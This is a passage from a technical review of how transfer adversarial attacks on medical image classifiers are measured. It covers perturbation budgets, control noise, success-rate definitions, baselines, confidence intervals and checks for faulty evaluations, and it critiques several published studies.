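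Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before testing transfer. The tester should then measure the largest change in the saved file, because rounding can push a perturbation over its limit, for example from 2.55 levels to 3.

### How success changes with the budget

Bortsova and colleagues tested transfer attacks at six perturbation budgets on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. All the networks started from random weights, and surrogates and targets shared their training data. The table gives the targets' AUROC, averaged over two architectures, and shows the budget in grey levels under each ε.

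| Images and perturbation | 0.01 (1.3) | 0.02 (2.6) | 0.03 (3.8) | 0.04 (5.1) | 0.05 (6.4) | 0.06 (7.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retina (0.86 before attack)** | | | | | | |
| FGSM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| FGSM, shuffled | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| PGD | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| PGD, shuffled | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
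| **Chest X-ray (0.75 before attack)** | | | | | | |
| FGSM | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| FGSM, shuffled | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| PGD | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| PGD, shuffled | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| **Lymph node (0.87 before attack)** | | | | | | |
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| FGSM, shuffled | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
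| PGD | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| PGD, shuffled | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The shuffled rows are for control noise, which is the same size as the adversarial perturbation but has no adversarial direction. Bortsova and colleagues made it by moving each perturbation's values to random pixels. Shuffling matches the size exactly, which Gaussian noise does only roughly, but it breaks up any smooth patterns in the perturbation. It therefore controls for the size of the changes but not their texture.

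At ε = 0.02, almost none of the damage came from general image corruption. FGSM lowered the AUROC on retinal photographs by 0.42, while the control, a shuffled version of the same perturbation, lowered it by 0.01. At ε = 0.06, the drops were 0.53 and 0.13, so general corruption could account for about a quarter of the effect. A study that used the larger budget without this control would attribute the whole drop to the attack. FGSM had also stopped improving on these photographs by ε = 0.04, so raising the budget further added very little.

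PGD did not clearly beat FGSM here. It was weaker on retinal photographs at every budget except the largest two, where the results were within 0.03 of each other. On chest X-rays, it was stronger only at ε = 0.04 and above. This fits the ImageNet evidence that extra optimisation on the surrogate may not improve an attack's success on the target.

For their other experiments, Bortsova and colleagues chose ε = 0.02, the largest perturbation that still looked subtle on all three kinds of image. Attacks at this size transferred substantially better than at 0.01 in most cases, but the perturbation was already faintly visible on chest X-rays. The first authors judged visibility themselves by comparing original and altered images side by side. They also calculated SSIM, but it has no accepted threshold for "invisible", and they think a blinded study with medical experts would be better. Until someone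 runs one, 0.02 is a sensible working limit for these datasets, though it may not be the point at which a radiologist would notice the change.

Testing several budgets can also reveal a faulty test. When Curl and colleagues raised the budget sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, average transfer success between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. All the single-surrogate attacks they tried, including one-step FGSM, also had success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. They conclude that attack success has little to do with the size of the perturbation. A more likely explanation is that their networks, which had not been trained on the medical tasks, misclassified most of the images before any attack. Testing at ε = 0 would have shown whether they did.

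### Whether medical classifiers are easier to attack

The claim that medical classifiers are easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs is based on white-box tests in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. The main tests used three ResNet-50 networks, trained for the same three diagnoses as those of Finlayson and colleagues. At ε = 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.00% on retinal photographs and chest X-rays and 0.43% on dermoscopy images. According to the study, attacks on everyday photographs often need an ε above 8/255.

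These figures are very good evidence that undefended medical classifiers fail under tiny white-box perturbations. They are weaker evidence for the comparison, because the 8/255 figure comes from another paper and concerns targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen label out of many. The medical attacks could succeed with any wrong label.

The study's results suggest that the number of classes matters. FGSM at ε = 0.3/255 left 16.3% accuracy on a two-class chest X-ray task and 3.0% on a four-class one, although the four-class network was also less accurate before the attack (84% against 94%). If more classes make an untargeted attack easier, an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes might also fail at a very small budget. A fair comparison of medical and ImageNet networks would need the same untargeted attack on both.

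Bortsova and colleagues question whether medical systems are very easy to attack without the weights, because the transferred perturbations in their study became visible before they worked well. They also consider ε a poor measure for comparing applications, because perturbations with the same ε may be both more effective and more visible on one kind of image than on another.

Their point about visibility seems right, but their evidence on transfer is too narrow to support the whole argument. They tested different budgets only with plain FGSM and PGD, on networks with random starting weights. When they used a surrogate and target with the same architecture and ImageNet pretraining, ε = 0.02 was enough to completely reverse the ranking of retinal photographs, with a perturbation they describe as almost imperceptible. So the objection holds for poorly matched surrogates and weaker attacks,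 but fails for at least one well-matched pair. It also doesn't address the white-box finding, since they ran no white-box attacks and tested no everyday photographs.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the straight-line approximation, an attack from a surrogate that keeps a share $r$ of the white-box effect needs a budget $1/r$ times as large to raise the target's loss by the same amount. If a classifier fails at half a grey level under white-box attack, a transfer attack would need one level with $r$ = 0.5 and about five with $r$ = 0.1. Five levels is roughly twice the limit that Bortsova and colleagues considered subtle.

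It may help to report the gap in perturbation budgets (ε) as well as in success rates. The tester can run both attacks at several values of ε, from 0 up to the point where the change becomes visible, and give the smallest budget at which each one succeeds on, say, half the images. A white-box attack that needs 0.5 grey levels and a transfer attack that needs 5 may both reach 100% at a large budget, where the gap in success rates would be zero.

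## Calculating the success rate and checking it

"The attack succeeds on half the images" is ambiguous, because papers differ on which images they count and what they treat as success. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers count a success only if the classifier labeled the image correctly before the attack, while some count any change of label.

### Five measures of success

In these formulas, $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the attacked image, $f$ the target's answer, $y$ the correct answer and $N$ the number of images. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

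| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Error after the attack | $\frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}[f(x')\neq y]$ |
| Success on initially correct images | $\frac{\sum \mathbb{1}[f(x)=y \text{ and } f(x')\neq y]}{\sum \mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]}$ |
| Fooling rate (share of answers changed) | $\frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}[f(x')\neq f(x)]$ |
| Targeted success (share of images assigned to a chosen class $t$) | $\frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}[f(x')=t]$ |
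| AUROC under attack | $\frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}[s(x'_i)>s(x'_j)]$ |

In the last row, $s$ is the target's score for the disease, $i$ indexes the $N_{+}$ diseased images, and $j$ indexes the $N_{-}$ healthy ones. A tie counts as half.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives these results on 100 images:

| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 40 | 40 |
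| Wrong before | 5 | 15 |

The error after the attack is 55%, success on initially correct images is 50%, and the fooling rate is 45%. Accuracy falls from 80% to 45%, a drop of 35 points, or 44% of the clean accuracy. A paper could report any of these figures as its attack success rate, so it is safest to publish the four counts as well. With more than two classes, calculating the fooling rate also requires the number of images on which the target changed from one wrong answer to another.

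In their study of robust defences, Wang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by testing only images that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. Error after the attack, success on initially correct images and the fooling rate are then equal. But the remaining images are probably easier than average, and adding one poor classifier shrinks the set for all the others.

The same study divides transfer success by white-box success on the same target, to account for some targets being harder to attack even with white-box access. This ratio and the transfer gap can rank targets differently. White-box PGD fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 32.2% of images, and the best transferred PGD attack fooled it on 7.4%, a gap of 24.8 points and a ratio of 23%. For an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, the figures were 14.2% and 2.2%, a gap of 12 points and a ratio of 15%.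 The ConvNeXt-B therefore has the smaller gap, even though the transferred attack achieves a smaller share of white-box success on it.

The ratio is misleading if the success rates count images the classifier already got wrong. If a classifier is wrong on 40% of images before any attack and 60% under a white-box attack, a transfer attack with no effect still gets a ratio of 40/60, or 67%.

### One dermoscopy result, calculated several ways

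In the 2018 dermoscopy test by Finlayson and colleagues, the transfer attack lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 37.9%, and the white-box attack lowered it to zero.

| Measure | White-box | Transfer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error after the attack | 100% | 62.1% | 37.9 points |
| Fall in accuracy, as a share of clean accuracy | 100% | 56.7% | 43.3 points |
| Success on initially correct images | 100% | 56.7% to 70.9% | 29.1 to 43.3 points |
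| Fooling rate | 87.6% | 49.7% to 74.5% | 13.1 to 37.9 points |
| AUROC | 0.000 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

Two of the transfer figures are ranges because the published accuracies do not show how many initially misclassified images the attack corrected. The target misclassified 12.4% of the images before the attack. If the attack corrected none of them, its success rate on initially correct images was 56.7%. If it corrected all of them, the rate was 70.9%, because more of the initially correct images must have become misclassified to produce the same final accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues designed every perturbation to produce the wrong answer, so corrections were probably rare and the true rates are probably closer to the lower figures.

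When an attack corrects no images, existing errors add the same amount to the white-box and transfer error rates, so they cancel in the gap. They still dilute it, because the gap is then a share of all images, including those on which no attack could do further harm:

$$\text{gap on initially correct images} = \frac{\text{gap on all images}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

Dividing the gap by the clean accuracy of 87.6% increases it only from 37.9 to 43.3 points. The same calculation would quadruple the gap if clean accuracy were 25%.

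### Why AUROC can be near zero while many answers stay right

AUROC ignores the threshold that accuracy depends on. For example, three melanomas might score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 after an attack, and three benign lesions 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90. Every melanoma scores below every benign lesion, so the AUROC is 0. But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier still labels two of the benign lesions correctly, so its accuracy is two out of six.

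There is a limit to how far the two measures can part. A diseased image that the classifier gets right scores above the threshold, and a healthy image that it gets right scores below it, so any such pair is in the correct order. Therefore:

$$\text{AUROC} \geq \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the classifier gets right, and specificity is the same share for healthy images. In the dermoscopy test, their product was at most 0.071. If both had been 37.9%, the product would have been 0.144, so the correct answers must have come mostly from one class. If half the images had been melanomas, for example, the target classifier would have been right on at least 65% of one class and at most 11% of the other.

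The type of error matters to some attackers. A dermatologist who wants to bill for unnecessary surgery needs benign lesions to look malignant, and someone who wants to hide cancers needs the opposite. In the balanced example, one of them would succeed on at least 89% of images and the other on at most 35%, though the overall error is 62.1%. Sensitivity and specificity under attack show which attacker would succeed more often, but accuracy and AUROC do not, even when a paper reports both.

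### What a targeted attack scores by doing nothing

The success rate of a targeted attack includes every image that the classifier would have put in the chosen class anyway. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) attacked seven architectures on three tasks with universal perturbations (one pattern for all images). The targeted "success" rate they measured without any attack was about 10% for melanoma, 25% for each class of retinal scan, 50% for pneumonia or a normal chest X-ray, and 65% for naevus (an ordinary mole).

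These baselines depend mainly on the mix of classes in the test sets. The 3,015 skin images included 2,016 naevi and 335 melanomas, while the retinal and X-ray sets had equal numbers in each class. Hirano and colleagues also added random patterns of the same size, which gave almost the same rates as no attack.

If $T$ is the targeted success rate and $B$ the baseline, the share of the remaining images that the attack moved into the chosen class is roughly:

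$$\frac{T-B}{1-B}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to some of their white-box results, with the random pattern as the baseline.

| Network and chosen class | Attack | Random pattern | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, naevus | 93.3% | 65.6% | 80.5% |
| Inception V3, melanoma | 94.4% | 12.2% | 93.6% |
| Inception V3, pneumonia | 93.3% | 47.2% | 87.3% |
| VGG16, melanoma | 40.4% | 8.3% | 35.0% |
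| VGG16, normal retinal scan | 32.4% | 25.4% | 9.4% |

The naevus and melanoma attacks on Inception V3 appear equally successful before the correction, but the naevus attack needed to change far fewer predictions. An attack on VGG16 with a 32.4% success rate had very little effect.

The formula assumes that the attack moves no image out of the chosen class, so counting directly is better when the individual predictions are available. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), which tests images altered by a generator, reports a conditional rate of this kind that excludes images for which the target class was already among the network's five most probable answers.

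A transfer result is even more misleading without a baseline. When Hirano and colleagues applied targeted patterns built on Inception V3 to other architectures, success was about 10% on skin images, 25% on retinal scans and 50% on chest X-rays, almost the same as the baselines. Someone who saw only "93% white-box, 50% transfer" for pneumonia would think the attack transferred about half the time, when in fact it did not transfer.

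Their untargeted attacks need the same comparison, but with the fooling rate. Each attack figure below is for a pattern built on Inception V3, and the last column gives the range for random patterns across the other six architectures.

| Images | On Inception V3 | On other architectures | Random patterns on those architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 92.2% | About 45% | 4.9% to 16.7% |
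| Retinal scans | 70.2% | About 2% | 0.2% to 1.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 81.7% | About 10% | 2.2% to 7.2% |

Only the skin attack clearly transferred. The fooling rate can make severe damage look moderate. White-box patterns made VGG16 call most X-rays pneumonia and VGG19 call most of them normal, but this changed only about half of each model's answers because the other half already matched. A classifier that gives nearly every patient the same diagnosis is useless, but on a balanced two-class task the attack's fooling rate is only about 50%.

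### Images with several diseases

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so there may be no single correct label for an attack to change. Ghamizi and colleagues propose k-accuracy, which compares the $k$ labels that the classifier scores highest with the top $k$ true labels:

$$\text{k-accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of labels in both lists}}{k}$$

If an X-ray shows effusion, atelectasis and infiltration, and the classifier's top three labels after the attack are effusion, nodule and atelectasis, the 3-accuracy for that image is 2/3. The model's 3-accuracy is the average over all images.

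The choice of $k$ can reverse a conclusion about which network is more robust. Among the six networks that Ghamizi and colleagues attacked, the one trained on the NIH collection (ChestX-ray14) seemed the most robust at $k=1$, with an average of 15.4%, compared with 2.8% for the one trained on a mix of collections. At $k=3$, the mixed network came first with 35.6%, and the NIH network scored 21.6%.

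The transfer gap also changes with $k$. For the network trained on the RSNA collection, 1-accuracy was higher after white-box attacks (8.1%) than after transfer attacks (7.1% to 7.3%), which suggests a negative gap. At $k=3$, accuracy was 21.2% after white-box attacks and 26.1% to 27.6% after transfer attacks, a positive gap of about 5 to 6 points.

Both versions lack a clean baseline. Guessing at random among 18 labels would score 5.6% at $k=1$ and 16.7% at $k=3$, so part of any rise with $k$ is due to chance. Ties are also a problem. If an X-ray has one disease and $k$ is 3, the software fills the other two places on the true list with diseases the patient does not have, and its choice depends on how it sorts equal values. It would be better to set $k$ to the number of diseases in each image and report healthy images separately.

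Their second measure, RISK, gives more weight to implausible errors. It uses a table of how rarely each pair of diseases occurs together in the NIH collection. If $i$ is the label that the classifier found most probable before the attack, then:

$$\text{RISK}=\sum_j p_j(x')\,C_{ij}$$

Here $p_j(x')$ is the score for disease $j$ after the attack, and $C_{ij}$ is high if diseases $i$ and $j$ rarely occur together. Infiltration often occurs with atelectasis but rarely with pneumothorax, so suppose $C_{ij}$ is 0.1 for atelectasis and 0.9 for pneumothorax. If the attack raises atelectasis to 0.8 and leaves pneumothorax at 0.1, these two diseases add 0.17 to RISK. If it leaves atelectasis at 0.1 and raises pneumothorax to 0.8, they add 0.73.

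Ghamizi and colleagues then aimed PGD at the implausible labels. The RSNA network had a k-accuracy of 0%, the worst possible, but also the lowest mean squared error, which would make it the most robust. Its RISK score was in the middle, at 0.24 in a range from 0.17 to 0.28.

RISK is useful for finding bizarre diagnoses, but it is a weak measure of harm to patients. An attack that hides a collapsed lung and adds no other disease could score very low. RISK is also hard to interpret without its value on unattacked images, because a classifier that gives every disease a moderate score will have a fairly high RISK without any attack. For most purposes, it seems clearer to report two rates for each disease: how often the attack hides it when it is present, and how often the attack adds it when it is absent.

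### A case for checking

Curl and colleagues report a transfer success of about 81% for single-surrogate attacks, but this figure is hard to interpret because they give no baseline. They tested seven networks on four medical datasets at five budgets, for a total of 3,500 combinations. That is far more than most medical studies test, but it cannot make up for the missing baseline.

Curl and colleagues count every wrong answer after the attack as a success and do not report clean accuracy, even though their networks had no medical training. Guessing evenly among the classes would be wrong on 89% of images in their nine-class tissue dataset, 86% in the seven-class skin dataset and 80% in the five-class retinal dataset. Most of the reported transfer successes could therefore be errors that were there before the attack. Curl and colleagues do not draw this inference, but several patterns in their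 results support it.

Success barely rose across the sixteenfold range of budgets, and for transfer between transformers it stayed between 91.4% and 92.8%.

The success rate also hardly depended on the surrogate. Attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded 81.2% to 82.4% of the time, whichever convolutional network generated them, and attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded 72.0% to 73.5% of the time. If the perturbations caused the errors, well-matched surrogates should succeed more often than poorly matched ones. The nearly constant rate for each target is instead what we would expect if the target already misclassified the images before they were perturbed.

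On the chest X-ray dataset, the transformers were wrong on 100% of images under both white-box and transfer attacks. A classifier that was already wrong on every image before the attack would give the same result.

The white-box attacks may have been so strong that the smallest budget tested, 2/255, was already enough, since medical classifiers can fail at even smaller budgets. This is a poor explanation for the transfer results, because about a fifth of the answers stayed right while the perturbation grew to a clearly visible 32/255.

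The ImageNet benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows a similar pattern for one of its targets, an adversarially trained network. Untargeted attacks on this network succeeded 40.0% of the time with FGSM, 39.7% with ten steps and 40.6% with momentum, while success rates for the same three attacks on VGG-16 ranged from 36.5% to 57.9%. Most of the targeted attacks succeeded on well under 1% of images. The benchmark also counts every wrong answer as a success, so errors the network makes without any attack probably account for most of the 40%.

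Errors on clean images can also make the transfer gap look much smaller than it is. The iterative white-box attacks of Curl and colleagues had success rates of at least 97.7%. The table shows what a white-box rate of 97.7% and a transfer rate of 81% would mean at different clean error rates if the averages came from one classifier and the attacks corrected no images.

| Assumed error before the attack | White-box success on initially correct images | Transfer success on initially correct images | Gap |
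|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.7% | 81.0% | 16.7 points |
| 50% | 95.4% | 62.0% | 33.4 points |
| 75% | 90.8% | 24.0% | 66.8 points |
| 80% | 88.5% | 5.0% | 83.5 points |

The same published figures are therefore compatible with very good transfer and with almost none.

#### The 1.1-point gap of the ensemble

Curl and colleagues reported 93.4% white-box and 92.3% transfer success for their ensemble attack, but the ensemble apparently included the target network. If so, the attack would produce the same perturbation whichever network they listed as the surrogate, and each target's single success rate would count toward both averages.

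The averages could still differ, because they weight the two families differently. The four convolutional networks and three transformers make 4 and 3 white-box pairs, but 12 and 6 transfer pairs. If the ensemble succeeded on 88.45% of images for convolutional networks and 100% for transformers, then:

$$\frac{4(88.45)+3(100)}{7}=93.4 \qquad\qquad \frac{12(88.45)+6(100)}{18}=92.3$$

These are exactly the published figures. The match is not proof, because two averages can always be solved for two unknown rates. But the solution could have included an impossible rate, such as one above 100%, and it didn't. The 100% it gives for transformers also fits their reported white-box rates of at least 99.5%, so the whole 1.1-point gap could come from the weighting.

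To measure transfer, the tester would hold out each target network in turn, attack it with an ensemble built from the other networks in its family, and compare the success rate with that of the best white-box attack on the same target. That attack is probably not the ensemble, because the single-network iterative attacks had higher white-box success.

### How much of a difference could be chance

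For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error for a success rate p measured on n images is approximately 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 50%, this is about ±7 percentage points for 200 images, ±4 for 500 and ±3 for 1,000. The formula fails near 0% and 100%, where it gives an interval of almost no width. If an attack fails on all 200 images, for example, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

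The interval for a transfer gap can be much narrower if the tester uses the same images for both attacks and records the result for each image. Let $a$ be the number of images that only the white-box attack fools and $b$ the number that only the transfer attack fools. Then:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{a-b}{n}, \qquad \text{95\% interval: gap} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the white-box attack fools 120 of 200 images and the transfer attack fools 110, with 108 in common. Then the white-box attack alone fools 12 images ($a$) and the transfer attack alone fools 2 ($b$), so the gap is 5 points, give or take 3.6. If the tester had used two separate sets of 200 images, the margin would have been 9.7 points, too wide to show a gap.

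These formulas assume that images are independent, but X-rays of the same patient are not. If the test set has several images per patient, the tester should calculate the interval by drawing whole patients at random with replacement, recalculating the gap, and repeating this a few thousand times. The same method gives an interval for AUROC. None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs, because measuring that requires retraining the networks.

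### Checks on a result

Carlini and colleagues warn against following a checklist mechanically, since a bad test can pass every item. These checks still catch the most common faults in a transfer study.

1. Measure the error at ε = 0. Send the unchanged images through the whole process, including resizing and saving, and calculate every success measure on them. Any "success" at this point is the baseline.
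2. Add control noise at every budget, and compare its damage with that of the attack.
3. Check that success rises with the budget. A white-box attack should approach 100% if the budget is large enough. At ε = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. A transfer attack may level off earlier, but a curve that is flat from the smallest budget suggests existing errors, and one that falls suggests a fault in the attack.
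4. Check that the white-box attack is at least as strong as the transfer attack, image by image as well as on average. If transfer wins on more than a few images, suspect a faulty white-box attack or gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether success still rises, and starting from at least ten random points. A query attack, which needs no gradients, is another good test.
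5. Try a targeted attack as well as an untargeted one. An untargeted attack has the easier task, so it should not lose. In the chest X-ray study by Ghamizi and colleagues, untargeted white-box PGD left the NIH network with a 1-accuracy of 13.8%, and PGD aimed at implausible labels left 2.7%. Unless the second attack had a larger budget, the first was far from the worst case.
6. Look at which network supplied the perturbation. If a target's result is almost the same for every surrogate, compare it with the baseline before concluding that everything transfers.
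7. Give a confidence interval for each success rate and for the gap, with the number of images and patients.

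## Comparing results between types of medical image

Published transfer rates vary widely between types of medical image, but the ranking of the types depends on the attack. When Finlayson and colleagues transferred PGD perturbations in 2018, retinal photographs were the easiest to attack and dermoscopy images the hardest. When they transferred a visible patch, dermoscopy images were the easiest. The universal patterns of Hirano and colleagues also transferred on skin lesions, but hardly at all on retinal scans or chest X-rays. Skin images therefore resist transfer at most under plain PGD.

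### The same experiment on three types of image

Bortsova and colleagues used the same experimental design for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, so their results can be compared more directly than results from separate studies. The table gives the target model's AUROC before and after transfer attacks at ε = 0.02, averaged over FGSM, PGD and two target architectures.

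| Surrogate and target | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.87 → 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.78 → 0.50 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Only the target pretrained, same architecture | 0.78 → 0.55 | 0.87 → 0.71 |
| Both randomly initialised, same architecture | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.41 |
| Both randomly initialised, different architectures | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.87 → 0.71 |
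| Both randomly initialised, same architecture, other patients | 0.75 → 0.56 | 0.87 → 0.67 |

With pretrained networks of the same architecture, lymph node images were the hardest of the three types to attack. AUROC fell by 0.26 on lymph node images, compared with 0.47 on X-rays and 0.94 on retinal photographs. With randomly initialised networks, lymph node images were the easiest to attack, and AUROC fell by 0.46, compared with 0.27 on X-rays and 0.42 on retinal photographs.

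This reversal holds only when the surrogate and target share an architecture and were trained on the same patients' images. Otherwise, retinal photographs are again the easiest to attack. The reversal also depends mostly on one architecture, DenseNet-121, according to the supplement by Bortsova and colleagues. When the surrogate and target were both DenseNet-121, PGD lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.34 on lymph nodes, but only from 0.75 to 0.56 on X-rays. When both were Inception-v3, the falls were much closer, from 0.84 to 0.44 and from 0.76 to 0.41. Each result comes from a single pair of trained networks, so an unlucky training run could have produced much of the difference.

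The most consistent finding is that plain gradient attacks transfer better on retinal photographs than on chest X-rays when both networks are pretrained. Finlayson and colleagues found the same pattern with a different architecture. But both studies used the same two public image collections, so the difference may come more from those collections and tasks than from the types of image.

### Does the benefit from pretraining explain it?

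Bortsova and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer better on tasks where ImageNet pretraining improves the classifier more. A network that gains a lot from pretraining has presumably kept more of its ImageNet features.

Their main results fit this order. Pretraining raised clean AUROC by 0.08 on retinal photographs, by 0.03 on X-rays and not at all on lymph nodes. Switching from randomly initialised to pretrained networks of the same architecture lowered the AUROC after the attack by 0.44 on retinal photographs and 0.17 on X-rays, and raised it by 0.20 on lymph nodes.

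Three tasks are very weak evidence for this, though. There are only six ways to order three tasks, so an unrelated property would match the order one time in six. The hypothesis also predicts no change on lymph nodes, where pretraining brought no benefit, but transfer became clearly weaker there.

The tests with small training sets are weak evidence against the hypothesis. On lymph nodes, pretraining lowered clean AUROC from 0.81 to 0.79, yet pretrained targets lost 0.06 to attacks from the same architecture, compared with 0.03 for randomly initialised targets. Most of that difference came from Inception-v3. The order of the three tasks again matched the hypothesis, but this is not independent confirmation because the tasks were the same as before.

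### Differences within chest X-rays

Results for a single type of image can differ as much as results for different types. Attacks reduced target accuracy to 15% in one of the two 2018 studies that used ChestX-ray14 and to between 43% and 59% in the other.

Ghamizi and colleagues trained networks on three X-ray collections and tested each network on all three. After white-box PGD at ε = 1/255, the network trained on the NIH collection (ChestX-ray14) gave the correct top label for 13.8% of NIH images, 34.4% of CheXpert images and 3.3% of PadChest images. The network trained on CheXpert scored no more than 1.6% on any collection, and the one trained on PadChest scored between 8.3% and 12.1%. Networks were not consistently more accurate on the collection they were trained on. Some of this variation may come from images the networks misclassified even before the attack.

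The transfer results could in principle show how much grey-box access (to the target's training data) helps an attacker. A surrogate trained on all three collections together comes closest to the grey-box case, and one trained on MIMIC, a separate collection, comes closest to the black-box case.

| Target trained on | Accuracy after attack from the combined surrogate | Accuracy after attack from the MIMIC surrogate |
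|---|---|---|
| NIH | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| CheXpert | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| PadChest | 9.3% | 9.0% |

Access to the data made no visible difference in Ghamizi and colleagues' table. In the X-ray tests by Bortsova and colleagues, training the surrogate on other patients raised the AUROC after the attack from 0.48 to 0.56. Ghamizi and colleagues' perturbations probably had too little effect for the choice of surrogate to matter, so their table is weak evidence that attacks transfer easily between hospitals.

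In *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020) give much clearer evidence of transfer. They trained four architectures on six CheXpert labels and attacked each with perturbations from all four. The table gives the target's AUROC, with white-box results in italics.

| Source of the attack | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
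| No attack | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DenseNet-121, PGD | *0.03* | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-50, PGD | 0.16 | *0.04* | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| VGG16, PGD | 0.15 | 0.15 | *0.09* | 0.37 |
| Inception-v3, PGD | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.57 | *0.05* |
| The other three together, PGD | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| The other three together, with random resizing | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

With the image type, attack algorithm and perturbation budget held fixed, the AUROC after transfer from a single surrogate ranged from 0.15 to 0.57. Inception-v3 was the worst surrogate for every target. It takes images of 299 × 299 pixels while the others take 224 × 224, so resizing may have damaged its perturbations. Its different design could also be the cause.

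Rao and colleagues used a very large budget. They give ε = 0.3 without a scale, which could mean anything from about 17 grey levels (if they applied it after ImageNet normalisation) to 77. Heavy noise alone could push an AUROC towards 0.5, so the results for the Inception-v3 surrogate may have little to do with the attack's direction. But noise would not normally reverse a ranking, so an AUROC such as 0.07 is good evidence of real transfer. It doesn't show that X-rays are easier to attack than the results of Bortsova and colleagues suggest, because Bortsova and colleagues used a budget of only 2.55 grey levels.

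### Whether more labels make a model easier to attack

Chest X-ray classifiers often predict many labels per image, while most retinal and skin classifiers in these studies predict one. If the number of labels affects robustness, that effect could be mistaken for an effect of image type. Researchers disagree about whether predicting more labels makes a classifier more or less robust.

Ghamizi and colleagues say that classifiers with several labels per image are much easier to attack because their decision boundaries are more blended. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* concludes that vulnerability rises with the number of classes, although Ghamizi and colleagues cite it as finding that vulnerability seems to fall as labels increase. In that study, white-box PGD at ε = 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 0.56% with two classes, 0.30% with three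 and 0.08% with four. These differences are tiny, the networks with more classes were also less accurate before the attack, and the Carlini–Wagner attack was least successful against the three-class model.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes its 14-label X-ray model as harder to attack than single-label models. White-box PGD at ε = 4/255 reduced accuracy to 0% on melanoma and diabetic retinopathy, but only to 45.5% on X-rays. Measured by AUROC, most of the contrast with retinopathy disappears: the X-ray model fell to 0.308 and the retinopathy model to 0.263. The models also had different architectures, and architecture can greatly affect robustness. Under the same attack, another melanoma network, VGG19, kept 52.8% accuracy, more than the X-ray model.

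Rao and colleagues also call multi-label classification harder to attack, mainly because targeted attacks performed poorly, although their untargeted white-box attacks worked very well. Curl and colleagues attribute the low transfer success between convolutional networks on CheXpert (52.8%, compared with 95.4% on skin images) to multiple labels. But those networks were not trained on medical images, so the attack success rates are weak evidence about the effect of multiple labels.

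Part of the disagreement comes from treating attack success on multi-class and multi-label models as the same thing. A multi-class model picks one answer from several, so each added class gives an untargeted attack another way to succeed. A multi-label model gives a separate yes or no for each disease, so the attack's success rate depends on how many answers must change to count as a success. Suppose an attack flips each of 14 answers with a probability of 20%, independently. Accuracy averaged over the answers then falls by at most 20 percentage points, but at least one answer changes on about 96% of images ($1-0.8^{14}$). Real labels are not independent, so the figures would differ, but a study that reports only one measure can make the same attack look weak or nearly perfect, depending on the measure.

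### Pathology, MRI, CT and ultrasound

In newer pathology studies, transfer results depend heavily on how the target model was trained. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) reports that, on the same type of image, transfer attacks lowered performance by about 3% to 4% for models trained with its own method and by 25% to 30% for models trained with an earlier one. The universal noise pattern that Wang, Yang and colleagues transferred between pathology models did more damage, but with a large perturbation budget.

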